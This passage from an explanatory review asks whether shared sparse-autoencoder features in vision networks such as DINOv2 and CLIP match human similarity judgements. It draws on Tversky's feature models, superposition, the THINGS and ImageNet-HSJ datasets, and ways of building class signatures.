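# Whether feature overlap in neural networks reflects human judgements of semantic similarity

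## What the question asks and the background it needs

The question is whether image classes that people judge to be similar also share more features inside a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur, a pointed ear or a metal barrel. Feature overlap is the extent to which two classes activate the same features, and semantic similarity is how alike in kind people judge two things to be.

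If people were asked which of a corgi, a collie and a revolver is the odd one out, nearly everyone would presumably pick the revolver. If they rated how similar each pair is, they would rate corgi–collie far above the two dog–revolver pairs, which would get similarly low ratings. A network matches these judgements, in the simplest sense, if the features active for corgis overlap more with those active for collies than with those active for revolvers. For example, if each class had 40 typical features, with 25 shared by corgis and collies and 2 shared by corgis and revolvers (invented figures), the network would rank those two pairs in the same order as people do.

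The revolver example is an easy case that almost any working network ought to get right, and most cases are harder. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave 473 people sets of three images and measured how often one person's choice of odd one out matched the majority's. The choices matched about 89% of the time on sets that tested whether people noticed a category boundary, but only 62% when the three images came from broadly different categories and 66% when all three came from the same one.

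### Activations, neurons and superposition

A vision network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is called its activations, and each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. The DINOv2 network that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* has 40 layers of 1,536 numbers each. Each list can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

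Many current vision networks are transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and carry one vector per patch, plus an extra vector (the class token) that summarises the whole image. Olson and colleagues use the class token, while Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use the patch vectors in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. A patch vector may represent a corgi's fur or the lawn behind it, while the class token mixes both, so the choice affects what "a corgi's features" means.

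A network's features can't simply be read off its neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout, and some real neurons do behave this way. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *VITAL* (2025), a paper on visualising what networks respond to, shows a unit in the widely used network ResNet50 that responds to burritos and the bodies of dogs, another that responds to mattresses and race cars, and a third that responds to submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a kind of songbird). Polysemantic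 neurons make it unreliable to compare classes by the neurons they share, because dogs and burritos would count as having a feature in common when they only activate the same neuron.

Superposition is the leading explanation for this. On this account a feature is a direction in activation space, not a single neuron, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

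h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image and wᵢ is its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. It has room for a great many more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use these to store more features than it has neurons. The price is interference: since the directions overlap, one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. The price stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Few photographs contain both a dog's muzzle and a gun's trigger guard.

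Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when the features were rare, it stored more of them along overlapping directions.

A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives an example in which three features share a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart. An image that contains only feature 1 and an image that contains only feature 2 have no feature in common. Their activation vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0 if the feature directions were at right angles, but here it is −0.5, as if the two images were opposites. Comparing whole activations therefore mixes up which features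 two images share with how the network happens to have packed its features into the available space. Shi and colleagues describe the same problem between networks, where two with identical features can look less alike than two that share only some of them. This is the main theoretical reason for comparing classes by their features, if those features can be extracted.

Superposition is well established in toy models but much less so in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear" what generalises. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another explanation, in which a network that can have only one neuron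 active at a time gets a lower training loss when that neuron represents two features instead of one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can try to recover those directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the vision network's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. These units are called latents, and the full set of them is the dictionary. The vision network stays fixed throughout. For an activation vector x with d numbers, an SAE does the following:

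1. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix E and adds a learned bias b, which gives n raw scores, one per latent. The number n is much larger than d; Olson and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 times as large.
2. A sparsifying step sets most scores to zero. In the basic version this is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number by zero, so that z = ReLU(Ex + b). A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest scores instead and zeroes the rest. Olson and colleagues varied k from 4 to 256.
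3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the original activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions that belong to the active latents, plus a constant c.
4. Training adjusts E, D and the biases to lower the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the latent values multiplied by a constant λ.

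Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer latents per image but reconstruct less accurately. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. TopK avoids having to balance the two terms by fixing the number of active latents in advance, but it allows a plain photograph as many latents as a cluttered one.

The three-feature example shows why this can work. Let the rows of E and the columns of D be the three directions, and leave out the biases. An activation that contains only feature 1 produces the raw scores 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative scores, which are only interference, to zero, and the decoder returns the original vector exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, so the correct two latents stay on, but at half the strength they should have. When all three features are equally present, the directions cancel and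 the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish it from the activation of an image with none of them. Recovery therefore depends on sparsity, and the correct latents can be on even when their values are wrong. This helps somewhat here, because one common way to compare two classes is to list the latents that count as active for each (the class signature) and see how much the lists overlap.

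Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the latents are the network's features. The argument for treating them as features is that an SAE is trained to find the kind of structure that superposition predicts, a sparse sum of more directions than there are dimensions, and that the latents often look cleaner than neurons do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports an early-layer neuron that appeared to respond to a jumble of things. The SAE split it into separate latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex local patterns. The paper presents this as an example and doesn't try to show how typical it is.

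However, the loss contains no term for meaning or for whether the vision network uses a direction. The researcher also picks the number of latents, so a dictionary of 12,000 latents is not evidence of 12,000 features, and a different width or random starting point can give a different dictionary. Reconstruction is also incomplete. The largest dictionary that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on average for any one piece of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that it explained "at least 65%" of the variance, so the latents may miss a good deal of structure. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latents" from "features" because the correspondence between them still has to be shown. Bricken and colleagues, who did much to popularise the method, say they are agnostic about whether networks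 are really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Stevens and colleagues treat each latent as a hypothesis to test. They encode an activation, change the value of a single latent, decode the result, add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and see how the vision network's output changes. If a latent seems to stand for a bird's markings, suppressing it should change the predicted species in the expected way, and in their examples it does. That is decent evidence that the network uses the direction, but it doesn't establish that the latent is a basic unit rather than a blend or a fragment of several.

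### The networks, ImageNet and WordNet

Three kinds of vision network recur in this research, and Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on one of each.

- Supervised classifiers, such as ResNet50, learn from images that people have labelled with one class out of a fixed list.
- CLIP learns from images paired with captions, by matching each image to its own text.
- DINOv2 learns from images alone, with neither labels nor captions.

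The differences affect what a match with human judgement would mean. In standard classifier training, the labels carry no information about how classes relate, so the training loss penalises labelling a corgi "collie" as much as labelling it "revolver". If a classifier learns shared features for the two dogs, the most likely reason is that they look alike. CLIP trains on captions, and people write "dog" about both animals, so it could learn the connection from the word. DINOv2 trains without text, so any groupings it learns come from images alone.

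Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Its classes come from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings. WordNet places Pembroke corgi under corgi and corgi under dog, and each of the 1,000 classes has a similar chain above it. Researchers can use this hierarchy to measure relatedness, treating two classes as close if a category containing both is only a few steps above them.

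Researchers can use WordNet without the expense of recruiting participants, but it does not record what people judge similar. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, point out that a person may find a beer bottle similar to a soda because both are drinks, or similar to cigarettes because the law restricts both by age. A single hierarchy of kinds does not represent the second reason well. Roads and Love also collected human judgements covering all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so researchers can compare networks directly with people on that dataset too. Showing that feature overlap agrees with WordNet does not show that it agrees with human judgements.

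### Three claims in one question

"Feature overlap reflects semantic similarity" can mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. Related classes share features. Corgis and collies have more active latents in common than corgis and revolvers do.
2. The amount shared follows human judgement. Across many pairs, the more similar people say two classes are, the more latents the classes have in common.
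3. What is shared is meaning, not appearance. Corgis and collies have latents in common because both are dogs, and not merely because both are furry and tend to stand on grass.

These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the next. If every animal in a dictionary shared the same 20 latents with every other animal and none with any tool, related classes would share features. But corgi and collie would overlap no more than corgi and trout, a pair that people judge less similar. A good match with human judgement also does not show that the shared latents represent meaning. Things of the same kind usually look alike, so the overlap in a network that registered only colour, texture and outline would still match human judgements on many pairs.

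Meaning can be separated from appearance by testing pairs of things that are the same kind but look different, or that look alike but are different kinds. Muttenthaler and colleagues give examples of both. Dogs and fish are both animals but look very different, and the standard vision networks in their study captured relations like this much less systematically than the similarity between dog breeds. One of those networks, a transformer trained as a classifier, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. These findings concern whole activations, not SAE latents, so they don't answer the question about features, but they suggest that a mismatch with human judgements would show up in pairs like these.

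The answer matters mostly for interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does in terms people can follow. Suppose someone explains that a network labelled a photograph a corgi because its latents for short legs and pointed ears were active. A reader who accepts this explanation relies on their own idea of which other photographs would activate those latents. If the latents group images roughly as people do, that idea will usually be right, and the explanation will apply to new cases. But the explanation will sound just as plausible, and mislead the reader, if the "short legs" latent also activates for footstools and loaves of bread.

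Matching human similarity judgements may also have a practical benefit. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained networks towards human-like similarity, accuracy at classifying images from a single labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. But a feature dictionary can group things strangely and still describe the network accurately. If a network represents lizards as similar to foliage, a faithful dictionary should show the features for lizards and leaves overlapping. A dictionary that grouped lizards with dogs instead would seem more plausible to people but would misrepresent the network.

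## How people judge similarity

Hahn et al. (2003) name two classical accounts of how people judge similarity. In one, people match lists of features, roughly as a researcher might match the signatures of two classes in a network. In the other, people compare positions in a psychological space, roughly as a researcher compares whole activations.

### Similarity as shared features

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky represented each object as a set of features, which could be parts (eyes), concrete properties (size) or abstract ones (complexity). The similarity of a to b rises with the features they share (A ∩ B) and falls with the features only a has (A − B) and those only b has (B − A). For example, if the features of block letters are their strokes, E is more like F than like I because it shares more strokes with F. The letter I shares one stroke with each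 of E and F, but it is more like F because F has fewer strokes that I lacks.

With some further assumptions, Tversky derived the contrast model:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. If all features are equally salient, f just counts them. In the invented example from the previous section, corgis and collies have 40 features each and share 25, so each has 15 that the other lacks. With θ = 1 and α = β = ½, their score is 25 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 10. Corgis and revolvers, which share only 2, score 2 − 19 − 19 = −36.

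Tversky also gave a ratio model, which keeps the score between 0 and 1:

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α·f(A − B) + β·f(B − A)]

If α and β are both 1 and f counts features, this is the Jaccard index, which comes to 25/55, or 0.45, for the two dogs. The Jaccard index is therefore one of many measures that Tversky's model allows. It makes two choices that Tversky left open, giving every feature the same weight, however prominent, and treating the two items' distinctive features alike.

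Simply counting features predicts similarity ratings to some extent. Tversky had 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, while another 40 listed each vehicle's features, with 70 seconds per vehicle. The number of features two vehicles shared had a correlation of 0.68 with their rated similarity. The number of distinctive features was a weaker predictor, at −0.36, and the two counts together had a correlation of 0.72. The combined correlation rose to 0.87 when Tversky weighted each feature by how many students had mentioned it and divided each shared feature's weight by the number of vehicles that had it. This was one small category, but it suggests that an unweighted count misses a fair amount of the similarity that features can predict.

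The weights people give to shared and distinctive features also seem to depend on the question. Tversky asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose the two Germanys as more different. Tversky argued that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinctive ones when judging difference, and that the students knew many of both for the two Germanys. If so, there is no single set of human weights that a measure of feature overlap could match.

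### Similarity as distance

In the geometric account, which the psychologist Roger Shepard did much to develop, items are points in a psychological space and similarity is nearness. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describe Shepard's "universal law of generalization", on which the tendency to extend what is true of one item to another falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

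s = e^(−d)

Moving from distance 0 to distance 1 cuts similarity from 1 to 0.37, while moving from 3 to 4 only cuts it from 0.05 to 0.02. The same change in distance therefore affects similarity much more when items are close together than when they are far apart.

Standard neural network layers compare things by dot products or cosines of vectors. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) argue that this is psychologically implausible for the reasons Tversky gave. Those reasons concern three rules that any distance must obey. Every item must be equally close to itself, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, and going directly from a to c can't be longer than going via b (the triangle inequality).

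Human judgements break the symmetry rule fairly reliably. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Tversky had two groups of 77 rate the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order of the names swapped between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. Letters flashed on a screen for about a millisecond produced the same asymmetry. People mistook a letter for one that contained it (such as an F for an E) 17.1% of the time, but made the reverse mistake only 12.4% of the time. The contrast model can explain these results if α is larger than β. People focus on the item they are asked about, so its distinctive features reduce similarity more, and the more prominent item has more of them.

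Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If similarity were nearness, the distance between Jamaica and Russia could be no greater than the sum of the two short distances, from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia. Tversky granted that such cases don't strictly refute the inequality, since similarity ratings don't come in units that can safely be added.

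The objections to distance as a theory of the mind also apply to the Jaccard index, even though it counts features, because one minus the index is a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose Jamaica has two geographical features, Russia has two political ones and Cuba has all four. The index is ½ for Jamaica and Cuba, ½ for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. The distances are then ½, ½ and 1, and 1 is the largest value the inequality allows for the third pair. If people saw the two similar pairs as any closer, while still seeing nothing in common between Jamaica and Russia, the index couldn't match their judgements.

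The asymmetry is probably a minor problem in practice. It affects ratings only under fairly narrow conditions, and Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. The contrast model also predicts symmetric answers when people are asked how similar a and b are to each other, which is closer to the question raters were asked for most of the large datasets.

### Which features count, and for how much

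The relevant features also change with the set of options, which is a more serious problem for feature counting. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Some of this change could be vote-splitting, because Norway gives people who lean towards Scandinavia a second option. The combined share for the Scandinavian countries fell only from 49% to 40%.

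In one of Tversky's experiments, students rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. Their ratings were higher on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Tversky argued that people ignore the feature "European" when every country on the list is European, because it doesn't distinguish any of them. On his account, the feature adds to the similarity of the European pairs once the list also includes countries such as Brazil and Uruguay.

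The general form of this objection is usually credited to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any two things share endless properties (a corgi and a revolver both weigh less than a tonne), so counting shared properties doesn't measure similarity until something determines which properties matter. *On the similarity of features* uses this point against Tversky, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so features can't be defined beforehand and free of context. Tversky partly conceded this. In *Features of Similarity*, a person first extracts a list of task-relevant features from everything they know about the object, and the model covers only what happens next.

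A sparse autoencoder supplies a feature list in advance, which addresses the objection about vagueness but not the one about context. A corgi's signature is the same whether it is being compared with a collie or a revolver. If people use different features for different comparisons, a fixed signature could at best match their judgements averaged over many contexts.

Some similarity comes from how items relate to each other rather than from their own features. Roads and Love, drawing on earlier work by Matt Jones and Bradley Love, note that people may find two things similar because they play related roles in a larger system or interact with each other. Turini and Võ (2022), in *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, found something like this for household objects. People judged two objects more similar if they belong in the same scene, and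 more similar still if they belong to the same cluster within it, as a toothbrush and a sink do. A vision network could pick up some of this because things that belong together often appear in the same photographs, but a match with human judgement would then partly reflect shared backgrounds.

According to the size principle, a shared feature counts more towards similarity when fewer things have it. The principle comes from a Bayesian account of generalisation. Suppose someone learns that corgis have some unfamiliar property and wonders whether collies have it too. The property might belong to all dogs, all mammals or all animals. If corgis are a random draw from the set of things with the property, the probability of drawing them is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things in the set. This probability is higher for the set of dogs than for the set of animals, so the smaller set becomes more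 credible. The strength of the generalisation from corgis to collies is the total credibility of all the sets that contain both.

Each such set can be read as the things that have a certain feature. This turns the account into a weighted count of shared features:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ, with wₖ proportional to 1/|hₖ|

where fᵢₖ is 1 if item i has feature k and 0 otherwise. (The weights take this form only if the sets were about equally plausible to begin with.) A feature that 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have would add 1/500 to the similarity of any two of them, while a feature that only five classes have would add 1/5, a hundred times as much. The Jaccard index gives both features the same weight.

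Peterson and Griffiths tested this on lists of features that people had written for 15 categories of 20 to 30 items each, such as birds, tools and clothing. They estimated the weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings and checked whether the features that more items had received lower weights. The average correlation between the (logged) size of a feature and its weight was −0.43, where a perfect fit to the principle would give −1. It was negative in all 15 categories and statistically significant in 13, the exceptions being reptiles and mammals. In a second group of 17 datasets the average was stronger, at −0.63, but few of the individual results were significant, because most sets had only a handful of features with any weight. (They also ran the test on the units of a vision network, which bears on the later question of how well shared features predict human judgements.)

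That is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but not for the exact 1/|h| formula. The fitting procedure also gave zero weight to about 72% of the features in the first group, so the correlation describes only the remaining minority. Tversky's improved measure for vehicles already included a similar discount, dividing each shared feature's weight by the number of vehicles that had it. However, Tversky introduced the discount together with the weighting by mentions, so the increase from 0.72 to 0.87 doesn't show how much each contributed.

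### Ratings and odd-one-out choices

The most direct way to measure similarity is to show people two items and ask them to rate numerically how similar the items are. This works well for small sets. Peterson and Griffiths collected ratings for five sets of 120 images, with at least ten people rating each of the 7,140 possible pairs in a set, for a total of over 71,000 ratings per set. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes make 499,500 pairs. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives poor scaling as the reason early work with ratings covered so few concepts. Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. Someone who has just rated a violin against a clarinet may rate a violin against a harp higher than they otherwise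 would, to spread out their answers.

The odd-one-out task measures similarity without a rating scale. *VICE* (2022), a paper on a method for analysing odd-one-out choices, gives the example of a person who sees a suit, a flamingo and a car and decides which two are most similar. The remaining item is the odd one out. Each answer shows which pair the person found most similar, but not by how much, so recovering degrees of similarity takes many answers.

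The third item also provides the context, and the design deliberately varies it. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a tomato in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. Next to milk and a table, the tomato goes with the milk, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk and wine may pair up as drinks. Next to a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw either. Averaging over many third items gives a similarity that isn't tied to any one context, which is the kind a fixed signature has some chance of matching.

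Zheng and colleagues treat choosing the odd one out as equivalent to choosing the most similar pair. The two tasks are logically equivalent, but the result for the two Germanys suggests that people may weigh distinctive features more heavily when asked which item differs. That could shift some choices, though probably not many.

### The THINGS judgements

The largest collection of odd-one-out choices uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects chosen to represent the object nouns of American English. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people recruited online. Each object appeared as one photograph, with no label or caption in the part of the data that Zheng and colleagues describe. People therefore had to judge from the picture, but they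 could also use what they knew about the object.

Even this is under half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. An average pair of objects came up about eight times, which is too few to estimate its similarity directly with any precision. The researchers filled the gaps with a model, called a sparse positive similarity embedding, which gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension. None of the numbers can be negative, and a penalty during fitting pushes most of them towards zero. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists:

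Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f · xⱼ_f

When a person sees objects i, j and k, the model's probability that they pair i with j is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

As an invented example, suppose the similarities are 1.0 for suit and car (both manufactured), 0.2 for suit and flamingo, and 0.1 for flamingo and car. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.22 and 1.11, so the model predicts that people will choose these pairs 54%, 24% and 22% of the time, respectively. Fitting adjusts all the objects' numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible while keeping the penalty small.

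This model has the same form as the weighted count of shared features, except that an object can have a feature to some degree. A dimension adds to the similarity of two objects only if both have some of it, and a dimension that only one of them has subtracts nothing, so this is a common-features model in Tversky's sense. It also looks a lot like a set of SAE latents, since only some of its dimensions are active for each object. In the first version, the median object had 14 of the 49 dimensions above zero. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version based on distances between points, which predicted people's choices slightly less well, a result that weakly favours features over geometry.

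The model found 66 dimensions in the full dataset, which one of the researchers named by hand, with labels such as "animal-related", "plant-related", "colourful" and "green". The number depends partly on the amount of data. The first version, fitted to 1.46 million choices, had 49 dimensions, and the extra data split some of these, for instance separating "plant-related" from "green". Hebart and colleagues estimate that the count would level off at around 67 or 68. The dimensions also vary somewhat with the random starting point of the fit. When Zheng and colleagues refitted the first version 11 times, about 39 of its 49 dimensions had a close match between any two runs. Hebart and colleagues ran the final version 72 times and kept the most reproducible result.

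The dimensions "green" and "colourful" describe appearance, so human similarity judgements, at least of photographs, aren't purely about meaning. This matters for the third claim in the previous section, that shared features capture meaning and not appearance.

The embedding can be used to compute a similarity matrix, in which the similarity of two objects is the probability of pairing them, averaged over all possible third objects. Hebart and colleagues also computed it with the third object restricted to the same category, such as animals or vehicles, which gives a more fine-grained measure. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) derives dimensions from the choices differently. It first turns the choices into a matrix of pairwise similarities, smoothed to allow for the small number of observations, and then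 breaks the matrix down into dimensions.

The main limitation of THINGS for studying vision networks trained on ImageNet is that most of its objects are too broad. To compare their data with existing animal ratings, Hebart and colleagues had to match "mandrill" to "monkey". *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) mapped the classes of another image collection, CIFAR-100, onto THINGS, and maple, oak and willow all matched "tree". THINGS is therefore much more useful for comparing dogs with fish and tools than for comparing corgis with collies and pugs.

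### Judgements of ImageNet pictures and finer distinctions

Roads and Love built ImageNet-HSJ to cover the ImageNet validation images. In each trial, a person sees nine images in a grid and picks the most similar and second most similar to the one in the centre. The version they describe has 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. After each round of data collection, an algorithm selected the trials likely to be most informative. Most random trials would have been uninformative, because people's choices would be close to arbitrary when, for example, a fire engine is surrounded by a banana, a squid and a parrot. Some trials also included a mirror image of the central picture, to catch people who weren't paying attention.

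ImageNet-HSJ covers many images but has few judgements for each. Each image was the central one in fewer than eight trials on average, and data collection for the full set was still under way when Roads and Love described it. When Vera matched ImageNet-HSJ to 68 of the CIFAR-100 classes, only 1,390 of the 2,278 possible pairs had at least ten relevant judgements. Researchers who want similarities for every pair must therefore rely on Roads and Love's geometric embedding, which represents images as points and models similarity with Shepard's exponential function of distance. Comparing feature overlap with both THINGS and ImageNet-HSJ therefore means comparing it with two different theories of similarity as well as two datasets.

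Levels is the odd-one-out dataset behind the agreement figures from Muttenthaler and colleagues in the previous section. To choose its triplets, Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, first grouped the ImageNet classes into 717 broader WordNet categories, so that the many dog breeds would count as one category and not be overrepresented. Coarse-grained triplets draw on three categories, fine-grained triplets on one, and class-boundary triplets on two. Five people answered each triplet. Participants answered fastest on the class-boundary triplets, which fits their higher agreement there. The design lets researchers check whether a network that separates dogs from tools also matches human judgements of similarity among dogs, which a single overall score can hide.

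NIGHTS, a dataset that Stephanie Fu and colleagues released in 2023, covers even finer differences. People saw a reference image and two computer-generated variations of it, and chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The images usually show the same kind of thing, so people were comparing details such as pose, layout and colour. NIGHTS is therefore useful for checking whether feature overlap follows similarity in appearance, but it provides little evidence about whether people see two classes as related.

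CIFAR-10H records how often people disagreed when sorting small, blurry photographs into ten classes. They were not asked to judge similarity, and Vera classes the data as a measure of confusability. The two are related, since people confuse things that look alike, but a violin and a trumpet are similar in kind and hardly anyone would mistake one for the other. Vera's results suggest that the distinction matters. In a network with random, untrained weights, distances between classes had a correlation of only 0.11 with human similarity in both THINGS and ImageNet-HSJ, but 0.53 with confusability in CIFAR-10H. The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on just 45 pairs of classes (the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.71). Still, if an untrained network can match CIFAR-10H this well, a good match is weak evidence of shared meaning.

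### The noise ceiling

When people disagree about a triplet, no model can predict every choice. If ten people split 6–3–1, a model that gives one answer can be right about at most six of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues estimated it by showing the same 1,000 triplets to many people and averaging the share who chose the most popular answer. Three such sets gave ceilings between 67.7% and 68.9%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the 66-dimension embedding scored 64.1%, so it covers nearly nine tenths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

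This kind of estimate is slightly too high, because the most popular answer in a sample gets some of its votes by chance. The bias is small with 20 or more people per triplet but large with five. If five people answered at random, the most popular answer would still get about 56% of the votes on average. This is a good reason to use the method Muttenthaler and colleagues used for Levels, which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether their answer matches the majority of the others.

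The Levels figures should be read differently, though, because the networks' scores measure how often the network, rather than a person, agrees with the majority. A network that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, however much individuals disagreed. The retrained networks in that study scored 66–69% on coarse-grained triplets, compared with 62% for people, which means they agreed with the majority more often than a typical person does, not that they were better at judging similarity.

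Average similarity judgements may not match those of any one person. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the two answers agreed about 86% of the time, compared with about 68% for answers from different people. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some people may have remembered their first answer, and true consistency is probably lower. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable differences in how they see things rather than from carelessness. A measure of feature overlap gives one number per pair of classes, so it can match only what people's judgements have in common.

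### Why WordNet is only a stand-in

Many studies use distance in WordNet in place of human judgements. One common measure, Wu–Palmer similarity, is twice the depth in the hierarchy of the most specific category that contains both items, divided by the sum of the items' own depths. It can be computed for every pair of ImageNet classes, and it partly reflects how people judge similarity. People agree far more on the class-boundary triplets in Levels, which rely on WordNet categories, than on the other triplets.

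WordNet distance is a poor guide to degrees of similarity. Zheng and colleagues compared their embedding with word vectors that combine patterns of word use with WordNet's relations. On 48 objects from different categories, the embedding's similarities had a correlation of 0.90 with human ones, and the best of these word vectors reached 0.39. The comparison doesn't test WordNet distance directly, and it isn't entirely fair because the embedding was trained on the same task. But it shows that a measure can miss much of human similarity even when it draws on both a taxonomy and a large body of text.

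A hierarchy of kinds also misses other sorts of similarity, such as that between the beer bottle and the cigarettes in the previous section. WordNet puts a corgi about as far from a dog lead as from a revolver, though people would presumably put the lead closer. WordNet distances can also be wrong because many words have several senses. In Vera's original mapping, 21 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes had an unintended sense, including "tiger" meaning a fierce person. These errors affected 42 of the 100 pairs in the test, but correcting them didn't change Vera's conclusion.

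## How the overlap between two classes is measured

To calculate the overlap between two classes, such as corgis and collies, from photographs of each, a researcher has to choose a layer, decide which latents belong to each class, and pick a formula for comparing the two sets of latents. Researchers make these choices differently, and some of the choices change the result a lot.

### From images to a class signature

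An SAE describes a single layer, so the overlap it measures applies only to that layer. Olson and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers and found little latent activity in the early ones. At layer 24, most latents fired either for one class or for a large number of dissimilar classes. The first kind can't be shared between classes, and the second adds overlap between classes with little in common, so neither is much use here. Latents that cover a group of related classes became more common in later layers, so a pair with low overlap at layer 24 could well have high overlap at layer 36.

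A layer may also contain information that the network never uses. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) coloured the clothing pictures in the FashionMNIST dataset and trained networks to classify them. A simple classifier could predict the colour from the activations even when colour had nothing to do with the label. Two classes could likewise share latents for a background that the network doesn't use to recognise either of them. Walker and colleagues suggest training SAEs on vectors that summarise how the network's output responds to its input, but most work still uses activations.

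Suppose a class c has N images, and zᵢₖ is the value of latent k on image i. Two simple rules for deciding whether the latent belongs to the class are:

- Share of images: pₖ = (number of images with zᵢₖ > τ) / N, where τ is a small threshold. The latent belongs if pₖ is at least some set share, such as 50%.
- Mean activation: mₖ = (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + … + z_Nₖ) / N. The latent belongs if mₖ is above some set value.

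These rules can select different latents. Suppose one latent fires at 0.2 on 90% of corgi photographs and another fires at 8 on 5% of them (invented figures). Their mean activations across all the photographs are 0.18 and 0.40. With a 50% cut-off, the share rule keeps only the first, which might stand for fur, while the mean rule with a cut-off of 0.3 keeps only the second, which might stand for a show rosette. The share rule seems closer to what people mean by a typical feature of a class.

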